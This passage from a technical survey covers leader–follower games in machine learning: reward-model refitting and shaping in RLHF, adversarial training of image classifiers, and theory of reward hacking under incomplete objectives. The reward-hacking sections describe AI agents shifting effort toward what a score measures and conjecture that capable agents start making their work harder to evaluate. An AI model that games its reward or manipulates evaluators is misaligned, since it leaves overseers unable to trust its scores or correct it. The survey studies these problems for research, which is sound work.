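|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers, labels from the policy itself | +3.9% | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
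| New answers, labels from the policy itself | +11.6% | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| New answers, labels from a reward model | +11.4% | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

The two variants that generate new answers gained the most, but DPO does not use new answers, so these results do not separate the effect of the extra gradient term from that of fresh data. Ding and colleagues left out repeated rounds of DPO as a main baseline because of the resources it requires. Gains on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, were small. The best variant raised the average score from 8.44 to 8.55 on Phi-3 and from 8.05 to 8.61 on Llama-3.

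### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. For example, if the current policy gives one answer in a pair four times as often as the reference policy did, and the other answer half as often, the pair gets a weight of 4 × ½ = 2. The reward model then fits best on the answers the current policy tends to give, without new answers or labels. Refitting after every update would take too long, so they refit after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

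A larger reward model, used in place of people, labelled the comparisons and judged how often the final policy's answers beat reference answers. For comparison, the table includes a method by Lang and colleagues that refits the reward model on new answers with synthetic labels.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | New answers, synthetic labels | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
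| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | not tested | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the weights can explain little of them. Very uneven weights make the fit unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that the new policy produces a million times as often then counts at most 1.4% more. In a separate test with one run per setting, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons, resetting only the KL penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point in stages. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less.

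### The case for refitting often

Refitting the reward model on fresh human comparisons needs only the gradient ∇_ν F. It makes no assumption about the curvature of the policy's objective, and it labels the answers the policy now gives. In the example with two answers, it leads to the better policy. Repeated refitting settles on a reward model that fits the answers it leads the policy to give, whereas the bilevel leader looks for one that makes those answers easy to predict.

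REBEL offers some evidence that going beyond refitting the reward model helps, because its baseline already refits. But its tasks were simulated robots, and it adds a simplified penalty instead of the full hypergradient. For language models, neither SAIL nor the reweighting experiments include a baseline that refits on the same number of fresh human comparisons. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to compute the hypergradient for a large model when new labels are affordable.

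Refitting needs new comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. Synthetic labels seem to be a poor substitute, since they did worse than standard RLHF in three of the four tests in the table. More frequent refitting isn't always better. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they refitted after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000. They suspect this is because the network that estimates expected rewards starts again after each refit and needs time to become accurate. This explanation concerns their training method, so it may not apply to others.

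### The best reward to commit to

The leader in the bilevel formula above wants accurate predictions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, instead give her the user's aim of getting valuable answers on average. They limit the reward to between 0 and B, because a very large reward moves the policy far from the reference policy and encourages reward hacking. She can then multiply an answer's weight by at most exp(B/β).

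Suppose the reward can multiply an answer's weight by at most 4. The reference policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the user values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward proportional to value multiplies the weights by 1, 2 and 4. The new weights are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.9, so the user gets (0.3 + 0.8)/1.9 = 0.579 on average. If the leader boosts only the third answer, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the user gets (0.15 + 0.8)/1.6 = 0.594. The best reward to commit to is therefore not the user's own utility.

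| Reward | User's average value, factor up to 4 | User's average value, factor up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Proportional to the user's value | 0.579 | 0.462 |
| Full reward for the third answer only | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| Full reward for the second and third | 0.560 | 0.467 |

Giving an answer more weight raises the user's average if the answer is worth more than the current average, and lowers it if the answer is worth less. So an answer should get either the full boost or none, unless its value exactly equals the average. Wang and colleagues prove in general that, for each prompt, the best reward is B for every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it, where the threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers. With a factor of 4 the threshold is 0.594, so the second answer falls below it and gets no reward. With a factor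 of 2 the threshold is 0.467, and the same answer gets the full reward. The user's values are the same in both cases, but the follower can move further with a factor of 4.

This resembles the robot that looked only one step ahead and needed extra points for fetching a trolley, except that here a KL penalty limits the follower. The advantage over honest reporting can be small, as in the table, but Wang and colleagues give an example where it is larger. A model leans to the political left 90% of the time, and the user values a neutral answer at 2 and a left-leaning one at 1. Using those values as the reward gives the user 1.23 on average, while using 3 and 0 gives 1.69. With only two answers, though, the designer could get the same result by tripling the original rewards.

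In the theorem, the learned reward model stands in for the user's true values, so only the cap B protects against its errors. The threshold also gives equal reward to all answers above it, so in practice Wang and colleagues replace the sharp cut with a smooth one. They used the shaped reward to steer two 8-billion-parameter models during text generation, without training any policy on it, and estimated the threshold from ten sampled answers per prompt. Shaping raised the average reward in every setting they report, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 1.87 to 2.04. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as good as or better than the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. With one steering method, anticipating the follower added only about 0.03 seconds to an answer that took 14 seconds.

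### Other orders of play

In all these methods, the reward provider leads and the policy follows. As Wang and colleagues note, STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses these roles, so the extra term appears in the policy's gradient. In principle, this term favours answers that lead the refitted reward model to give higher scores, whether or not people like those answers. The method therefore depends on good labels to keep the reward model accurate.

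In another group of methods, "Stackelberg" refers to a game between two policies that answer in sequence. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the leader policy answers a prompt, and the follower policy sees that answer and tries to write one that people will prefer. The method uses a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, rather than a reward model, so it avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption that scores can rank all answers in one order.

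That assumption fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reward model fitted without comparisons of A and C will favour A, while one fitted without comparisons of A and B will favour B. In the sequential game, the leader answers A, because A loses to its best reply by the smallest margin, and the follower replies C. Unlike the leaders in Conitzer's games, this leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees the actual answer, not just the odds.

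Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model this way. A preference model scored the leader's answers above the original model's 73% of the time and the follower's answers above them 80% of the time. The leader did no better than a rival method in which both policies move at once, so the benefit came from the second answer, which doubles the amount of text to generate. At 8 billion parameters, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but fell to 61.9% for the follower.

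In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the same order of play to choose which comparisons people should label next. They train several preference models on the same data and measure how much the models' predictions differ on a pair of answers. The leader policy writes an answer that leaves little room for disagreement, and the follower policy looks for a second answer that causes as much disagreement as possible. They prove that the game has a single equilibrium when both policies have KL penalties. In small experiments where a synthetic judge stood in for people, the trained policies found more pairs on which the preference models disagreed strongly and ranked the answers in the wrong order. Because the search relies on disagreement, it can miss an error that all the preference models share.

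## Adversarial training as a game with an attacker

The followers in the previous sections pursued their own rewards, and any harm to the leader was a side effect. An attacker is a follower who gains when the leader loses. Researchers have studied this case mostly with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary classifier got 88% of pictures right on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. The classifier got none right when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

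### The min–max objective

In adversarial training, the developer trains the classifier on altered pictures. She looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst alteration the attacker may make:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the alteration, ε is the size limit on alterations, and L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. Each training step solves the inner problem approximately and then adjusts θ on the altered pictures. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the picture in small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls it back whenever the total alteration exceeds ε. In Pinot and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack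 from 0% to 42% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88% to 83%.

In this game the developer leads by fixing θ and the attacker follows. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for networks of a given structure, provided the parameters stay within fixed bounds and the loss is continuous. The equilibrium parameters are the ones that solve the formula above. Unlike in the reward designer's case, ties don't matter here. The attacker's gain is exactly the developer's loss, so her loss is the same whichever of several equally good attacks the attacker chooses.

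Some papers reverse the roles and make the attacker the leader. In *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta, 2022), the attacker first chooses one of two attacks on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. The defender then retrains the classifier on the altered images. Gao and colleagues also analyze a game in which the attacker must choose the alterations before the developer picks a network.

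Either the developer or the attacker can be modeled as the leader, depending on whose move the other sees before acting. The developer leads if she releases a model that attackers can then study, as when she publishes its parameters and can't recall it. The attacker leads if the attack is already in circulation, like a spam template, and the developer can retrain before she meets it again. A spam filter that she updates every day is somewhere in between.

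### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the developer has two models and the attacker has two attacks. The table shows her loss, which is 1 if the attack succeeds.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 |

If the defender commits first to one model, the attacker chooses the attack that beats it, and she loses 1. If she commits to choosing between the models with a fair coin toss, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result, either attack succeeds half the time and she loses 0.5 on average. If the attacker commits first, she picks the model that withstands the attack and loses 0.

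Stackelberg's firm gained by leading because its rival responded by producing less. The adversarial training game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is the other's gain, so a player never benefits from showing its move first. Gao and colleagues prove that, for networks and a finite set of images, the developer's loss is highest when she leads with a fixed network, lowest when the attacker leads, and in between when both sides randomize and move at once. Some of these losses may be equal.

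The table also shows why training against earlier attacks can fail. The attacker uses Attack 2 against Model A, so the developer switches to Model B. The attacker then switches to Attack 1, and the developer returns to Model A. Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers with two labels when the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering pictures. No fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other, so after the developer trains against the best attack on her current classifier, a different attack becomes the best one.

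This is compatible with the existence result of Gao and colleagues. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the attack must be a best response to the model, but the model need not be a best response to the attack. The developer might want to switch models after seeing the attack, but she has already committed to hers.

### Randomized models

Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The developer finds the best attack on the first classifier, adds a second classifier that best responds to that attack, and picks one of the two at random for each picture. In their example, pictures are points on either side of a line, and an attacker can push 8 of them across. Adversarial training bends the line, which blocks 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, leaving 7. When two classifiers are mixed with equal odds, 2 attacks always work and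 9 work half the time, for an average of 6.5.

In the table, the coin toss gives the developer a loss of 0.5 whether or not she moves first. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, show that the order of moves never matters when both sides may randomize. The lowest loss the developer can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can force, so approximate equilibria always exist. They also give the first algorithms for learning the developer's mixture of classifiers.

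The experimental evidence for mixtures was weaker than it first looked. Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, against 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then designed an attack for mixtures and tested it on five network designs. Under that attack, the mixtures did worse than a single adversarially trained model.

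A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two models helps. Let E₁ and E₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool the first and the second model. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but never both with the same alteration. Equal odds then give a loss of

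$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_1 + E_2 - D),$$

and this beats the better of the two models exactly when D is larger than the difference between E₁ and E₂. In the table, all three shares are 1 and the formula gives 0.5. If the condition fails, the developer should use the better model every time. Uneven odds are never the only best choice. In practice D tends to be small, because an alteration that fools one network often fools another.

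Under this theory, the original 55% accuracy looks impossible. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the method of Pinot and colleagues produces a second model that an attacker can fool on every picture. The first model was fooled on at least 58% of pictures, and the mixture used it 80% of the time. An attacker who targets the first model on the pictures where it can be fooled, and the second model on the rest, therefore succeeds at least 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42% = 54.8% of the time. Accuracy is then at most about 45%, so the attack used in the original test must have missed successful alterations.

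Randomizing also matters less if the developer can combine her models. Suppose there are three models, and each of three attacks fools only one of them, a different one each time. A model picked at random is fooled 1/3 of the time, while a majority vote is never fooled. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a general version, in which the developer draws the random choices in advance and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. If the number of votes grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, the majority vote's loss is likely to stay closely related to the randomized classifier's.

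A vote requires running every model, whereas a mixture runs only one. A later paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag uses this to make a more modest case for randomizing. Their training method, BARRE, produced mixtures about as robust as adversarially trained single models and voting ensembles, with a fraction of the computation for each answer. But a mixture has a weakness that a fixed model lacks, because an attacker can retry. If the mixture draws a model afresh for every query, an attacker with a 50% chance per try has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries.

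### Anticipating the attacker's response

In an exactly zero-sum game where the attacker has a unique best attack, the part of the hypergradient that accounts for the attacker's reaction is zero. That attack already maximizes the developer's loss, so a slight shift in it has no first-order effect on the loss. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore treat the altered pictures as fixed data when it updates the model.

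The reaction matters when the attacker wants something other than the developer's loss. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, study several organizations that each fit a linear model, followed by one attacker who sees all the models and sends the same altered data to everyone. The attacker wants the predictions to come close to a target z and pays λ times the squared size of the alteration. With a single model that predicts θ times x, the attacker's best response is

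$$x^* = \frac{\lambda x + z\theta}{\lambda + \theta^2}.$$

Suppose θ = 2 and x = 1, so the prediction without an attack is 2, and the attacker wants a prediction of 6 with λ = 4. The attacker changes x to 2, and the prediction becomes 4. If x stayed at 2, a slight increase in θ by the developer would raise the prediction by 2 per unit of θ. But the attacker responds by lowering the chosen x by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the prediction rises by only 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and ignoring this response overstates the slope by a third.

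Tong and colleagues replace each organization's loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimize, and show that the resulting game has a single symmetric equilibrium. In their experiments, the equilibrium models were significantly more robust than ordinary regularized regression. Their theory assumes that everyone knows λ and how often attacks occur, but they relax this assumption in the experiments.

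Neural networks have no such formula for the best attack, but a developer can still calculate how changing the model's parameters would change the attack's final alteration to the input. An attack of five PGD steps is a chain of calculations that starts from the parameters, so the developer can differentiate through all five steps, which is called unrolling. Zuo and colleagues used unrolling in 2021 for adversarial regularization, which penalizes a model when small alterations to its input change its output. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues treated fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking in a single step, as a bilevel problem.

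Both methods address attackers that stop early. A one-step attack rarely finds the worst alteration, so the effect of the attacker's reaction, which ordinary training ignores, may not be small. Running more attack steps would also shrink this effect, which vanishes once the attack is the best possible. A stronger attack is therefore an alternative to unrolling, which needs more memory for every step it differentiates through.

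### When the loss is not the error

Developers want few wrong answers, but the number of wrong answers changes in jumps, so training has no slope to follow. They therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that is high when the classifier does badly. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Robey and colleagues object that with a surrogate loss, the game is no longer zero-sum in the way the theory assumes.

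Minimizing the surrogate is reasonable for the developer, because a low enough cross-entropy rules out an error, but an attacker who maximizes it is not guaranteed to cause one. Suppose one alteration gives the correct label a score of 1 and two wrong labels scores of 0.9 each. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 1.03. Another alteration gives the correct label a score of 0 and the wrong labels 0.1 and −10. The classifier is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.74. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy would choose the first alteration and miss the error that the second causes.

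One remedy is for the attacker to maximize the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so maximizing it finds an error whenever one exists. Gao and colleagues claim that if the developer also minimizes this loss, she gets the network with the highest accuracy under attack. Their proof has a gap because she minimizes an average over the pictures. A network with worst-case margins of −10 and +1 on two pictures has an average of −4.5 and gets one picture wrong. A second network with margins of −1 and −1 gets both right, but its average is higher, at −1, so training would choose the first network.

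The surrogate also explains why the attack on mixtures failed. Suppose that one model errs if an attacker moves an input more than 1 unit east, and the other errs if the attacker moves it more than 1 unit north. The attacker may move the input 1.2 units in total. Moving it straight east fools the first model, so a mixture that picks each model half the time errs half the time. The standard attack instead raises the average loss of the two models, which is highest to the north-east. There the input has moved only 0.85 units in each direction, so neither model errs and the defence wrongly appears perfect.

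Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for mixtures of linear classifiers, the standard attack can miss an alteration that would fool the mixture. Their replacement takes the models one at a time, looks for an alteration that fools each, and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. They also warn that training can exploit the flaw in the standard attack. Some methods train the models in an ensemble to have dissimilar gradients, which weakens an attack that averages over the models and artificially raises the measured robustness. The score from a weak attacker is a proxy reward, and a developer who selects models by it may get models that resist that attack but are easily fooled by a better one.

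### How close a trained attacker comes to a best response

An alteration that fools a model proves a weakness, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is robust. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the attacker's best response. In the results above, the gap between the two was large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. This problem has recurred, sometimes even when testers tried to adapt their attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in 2020, although most of the original papers had tested against attacks designed for their own defence.

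The attacker's best response can be computed exactly for Tong and colleagues' linear models. For mixtures of linear classifiers, the replacement attack always finds a successful alteration if one exists and every model was right beforehand, but it may not find the most damaging one. It has no such guarantee for deep networks. The alternative is to prove a limit without simulating an attacker, as randomized smoothing does. It adds random noise to the input and derives a size below which no alteration can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The proof covers only alterations of limited total size.

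The theory fits language models less closely than image classifiers. Developers can train a second model to write messages that elicit forbidden answers, and train the first to resist them. Messages have no natural size limit, so the attacker's options are much harder to search than small changes to a picture. The game also isn't zero-sum, because the developer has to reward useful answers to harmless requests as well. Otherwise, a model could defeat any attacker by refusing every request.

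An attacker that learns alongside the defender does not meet Garrido-Merchán's condition for a follower, and it has only trained against earlier versions of the defender. Freezing the released model and training a new attacker against it from scratch would give a developer a better estimate of what a follower would do.

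## What theory predicts about gaming an incomplete objective

A follower can harm the leader without opposing her, by neglecting whatever her score leaves out. Economists first worked this out for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests.

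### Effort moves to what the leader measures

In their model, an employer announces a wage that depends on measured performance, and the worker then decides how much effort to put into each task. The best bonus depends on how effort on one task affects effort on the others. Suppose an extra hour of teaching either basic skills or creative thinking is worth 1 to a school, but the tests cover only basic skills. Leaving aside the risk that noisy test scores impose on the teacher, if each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour away from creative thinking, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per hour. If it takes away a full hour, the best bonus is zero. If it instead adds half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus rises to 1.5.

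Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best when part of a job can't be measured. In their example, a customer can easily check whether a home builder finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all the builder's attention to speed, leaving the job worthless.

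This result depends on the builder doing useful work without a bonus. A policy trained from scratch does nothing useful until a reward shapes it, so its designer has no equivalent of the fixed wage. A language model that has already learned to imitate good answers is more like the builder, so its designer can reasonably choose not to train it on a reward.

### The finite-evaluation model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that:

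1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, N in total.
2. The evaluator reports on only K of them, where K is smaller than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. Each tool the agent can use adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools.

Let w be the value of a dimension to the leader and r its weight in the score. The agent behaves as if each dimension had the effective weight

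$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers dimension } i,\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the agent behaves as if it shared the leader's aims, and near 1, it follows only the score. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They claim only that the formula fits the agent's behaviour, not that the agent literally calculates anything.

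Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 1 unit of effort, and the evaluator scores only the first dimension, with weight 1. If λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.25.

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on the scored dimension | Effort on the other | Value to the leader |
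|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 |

A small gap does very little harm, because moving a little effort away from the best split barely changes the total. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unscored dimension, and that the leader always loses something. The proof uses the formula and diminishing returns to effort.

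They also define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true one, and suggest that developers calculate it before deployment. Developers would get the weight r from the gradient of the reward model and w from experts or users. According to their corollary, the agent puts too much effort into a scored dimension if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The example contradicts this. With λ = 0.5, the scored dimension has an index of 1 but gets 0.8 units of effort instead of 0.5. If the evaluator lowers its weight to 0.8, the index falls to 0.9, but the agent spends 0.76 units on it, still above 0.5. Because effort is limited, the agent's allocation depends on how a dimension's index compares with the others. The unscored dimensions do have the lowest index, so the prediction about them holds, but the index can only rank dimensions that someone has listed.

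### Counting dimensions is not enough

Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking is unavoidable because no finite evaluation can measure every aspect of quality. They say that combining every dimension into one overall score would not solve this, because a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled.

The example shows why this reply fails. Suppose the evaluator outputs one number, the sum of the two qualities. That number equals the leader's true objective, so both effective weights are 1, and the agent splits its effort evenly and achieves the full 1.414. The evaluator reports one dimension out of two, which satisfies the second assumption, but the proof relies on the stronger assumption that some dimensions have no effect on the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that a single score can perfectly represent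 the ordering a task needs.

Real scores rarely match the true objective this closely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the errors into wrong weights on the right qualities, a different measure of the same concept, and a measure that covers only part of the domain. In the finite-evaluation model, wrong weights also distort effort even if the evaluator covers everything. How much hacking to expect therefore depends on the errors in a particular score and has to be tested empirically.

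The claim about tools has a similar gap. If every pair of tools interacts, 5 tools create 5 + 10 = 15 dimensions and 50 tools create 50 + 1,225 = 1,275. An evaluator with 3 checks per tool covers all 15 dimensions with 5 tools, but only 12% of the dimensions with 50. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless the amount of evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They then conclude that the distortion keeps growing, but this relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which they don't prove.

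Whether it does depends on how the weight of the score changes. The table gives the leader's value as a share of the best attainable value, using the square-root model with λ = 0.5 and many dimensions worth 1 each.

| Share of dimensions scored | Weight 1 on each scored dimension | Fixed total weight, shared among the scored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
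| 1% | 99.5% | 20% |

In the middle column, the agent puts only about 4% of its effort into a score that covers 1% of the dimensions, and divides the rest sensibly. In the last column, the same pressure falls on fewer dimensions, which supports Wang and Huang's conclusion. That setup is probably closer to reinforcement learning, where all the reward comes from whatever the grader covers, but this is an assumption about training that their axioms don't include.

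### Conjectures about weakening the evaluator

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students. The teacher corrupted the measure itself, which is a different kind of gaming from shifting effort towards it. Wang and Huang call shifting effort the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, an agent spends resources on making its work harder to evaluate.

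They conjecture that an agent moves from the first regime to the second once its capability passes some threshold. A weak agent gains more from improving its work than from confusing the evaluator. As its budget grows, extra work brings diminishing returns, and at some point the agent gains more from confusing the evaluator, even though its aims have not changed. They also conjecture that, within some range of capability, a more capable agent may leave the leader worse off.

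Neither conjecture has a proof. Both add the assumption that evaluators lose coverage as agents become more capable, and Wang and Huang say they have not shown in general that the agent's gain from manipulation crosses its cost only once.

### Whether any proxy is safe at every stage

These results describe where an optimizing agent ends up. The hackability test of Skalse and colleagues also covers the policies on the way there, because it checks whether the proxy and the true objective rank any two policies in opposite order. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom passes the test as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning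 the kitchen, but the two are equally good by the true objective, so that pair is not reversed, and neither is any other.

The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 by the proxy and is worth 0.9, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, and the true reward ranks the second higher. Randomizing lets the robot change a policy's value by any small amount, which can turn a tie under the true reward into a ranking opposite to the proxy's. Their theorem about constant rewards relies on this idea, and its one exception is a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

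Restricting the policies to those that nearly maximize the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not make a useful unhackable proxy possible, because both sets still allow small changes in policy. With a finite list of policies, such a proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal as hacking, even when it involves a policy that scores badly on the proxy but does great good, which training would be unlikely to find.

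### Omitted qualities that compete for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimizing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than before. In their example, the designers of a recommender system value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four levels at 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and quality of engagement.

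Suppose the system starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, worth 16 in total. Moving resources towards the rewarded pair raises the total at first, to 20 when all four levels are 5. The proxy keeps rising until the levels are 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, but by then the total has fallen to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum.

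Here the minimum is 0, which limits the damage. To see what can happen when the minimum is much lower, suppose that keeping an attribute at level s uses e^s units of a resource, and that two attributes share 2 units. Both start at 0. Rewarding only the first can never raise it above 0.69, but the system will keep lowering the second without limit for ever smaller gains in the first. They prove that this happens for every incomplete proxy, provided that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. It doesn't happen if attributes trade one for one at every level, because favouring one of them then does no overall harm.

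This model and the finite-evaluation model make different predictions about capability. In the earlier square-root example with λ = 0.5, quadrupling the agent's effort doubles the leader's value, from 1.342 to 2.683. The gap to the ideal also doubles, but the leader is still better off with the stronger agent because a neglected quality cannot fall below zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, further optimization eventually leaves her worse off than if she had no agent.

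They offer two remedies. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but the system must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can revise the proxy as the world changes, rewarding whichever attributes currently bring the most value per unit of resource. In the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four levels reach 5, all four attributes bring equal value per unit of resource, and the human should stop.

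In the second remedy, the leader gives up commitment, which was the source of her advantage in Stackelberg's model. The remedy works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. If the system can waste resources, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

### Where to stop optimizing

In the recommender example, the leader would do best to stop training partway. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study how often stopping early is best and how to find the stopping point. They describe each policy by its occupancy, which is how often it takes each action in each state. A reward assigns a fixed amount to each action in each state, so a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The occupancies of all possible policies form a shape with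 flat sides, and optimizing a reward means moving across that shape in one direction until reaching a corner.

For example, a factory robot can do up to 3 inspections an hour. It can also make up to 5 units an hour, less a third of a unit for each inspection. The proxy counts only units, while the owner values units and inspections equally. The robot starts with 3 inspections and no units, worth 3 to the owner. Training first raises output to 4 units without reducing inspections, which raises the value to the owner to 7. After that, the robot can make more units only by doing fewer inspections, so it ends with 5 units and no inspections, worth 5 to the owner.

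An owner who doesn't know the true reward exactly may still know how far it can be from the proxy, which Karwowski and colleagues measure as an angle. If the angle is at most 45 degrees, as in the example, a step that points within 45 degrees of the proxy's direction raises every reward she considers possible. The first stretch points exactly along the proxy, but the second is 72 degrees away from it, so she should stop at the corner. If she knew that the angle was at most 10 degrees, she could allow steps up to 80 degrees away and carry on. By stopping, she therefore gives up some reward whenever the proxy was better than she feared. For example, if she cared only about units, she would lose the fifth one.

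Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell. The drops were milder for agents that gave less weight to later rewards. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's own proxy would fail.

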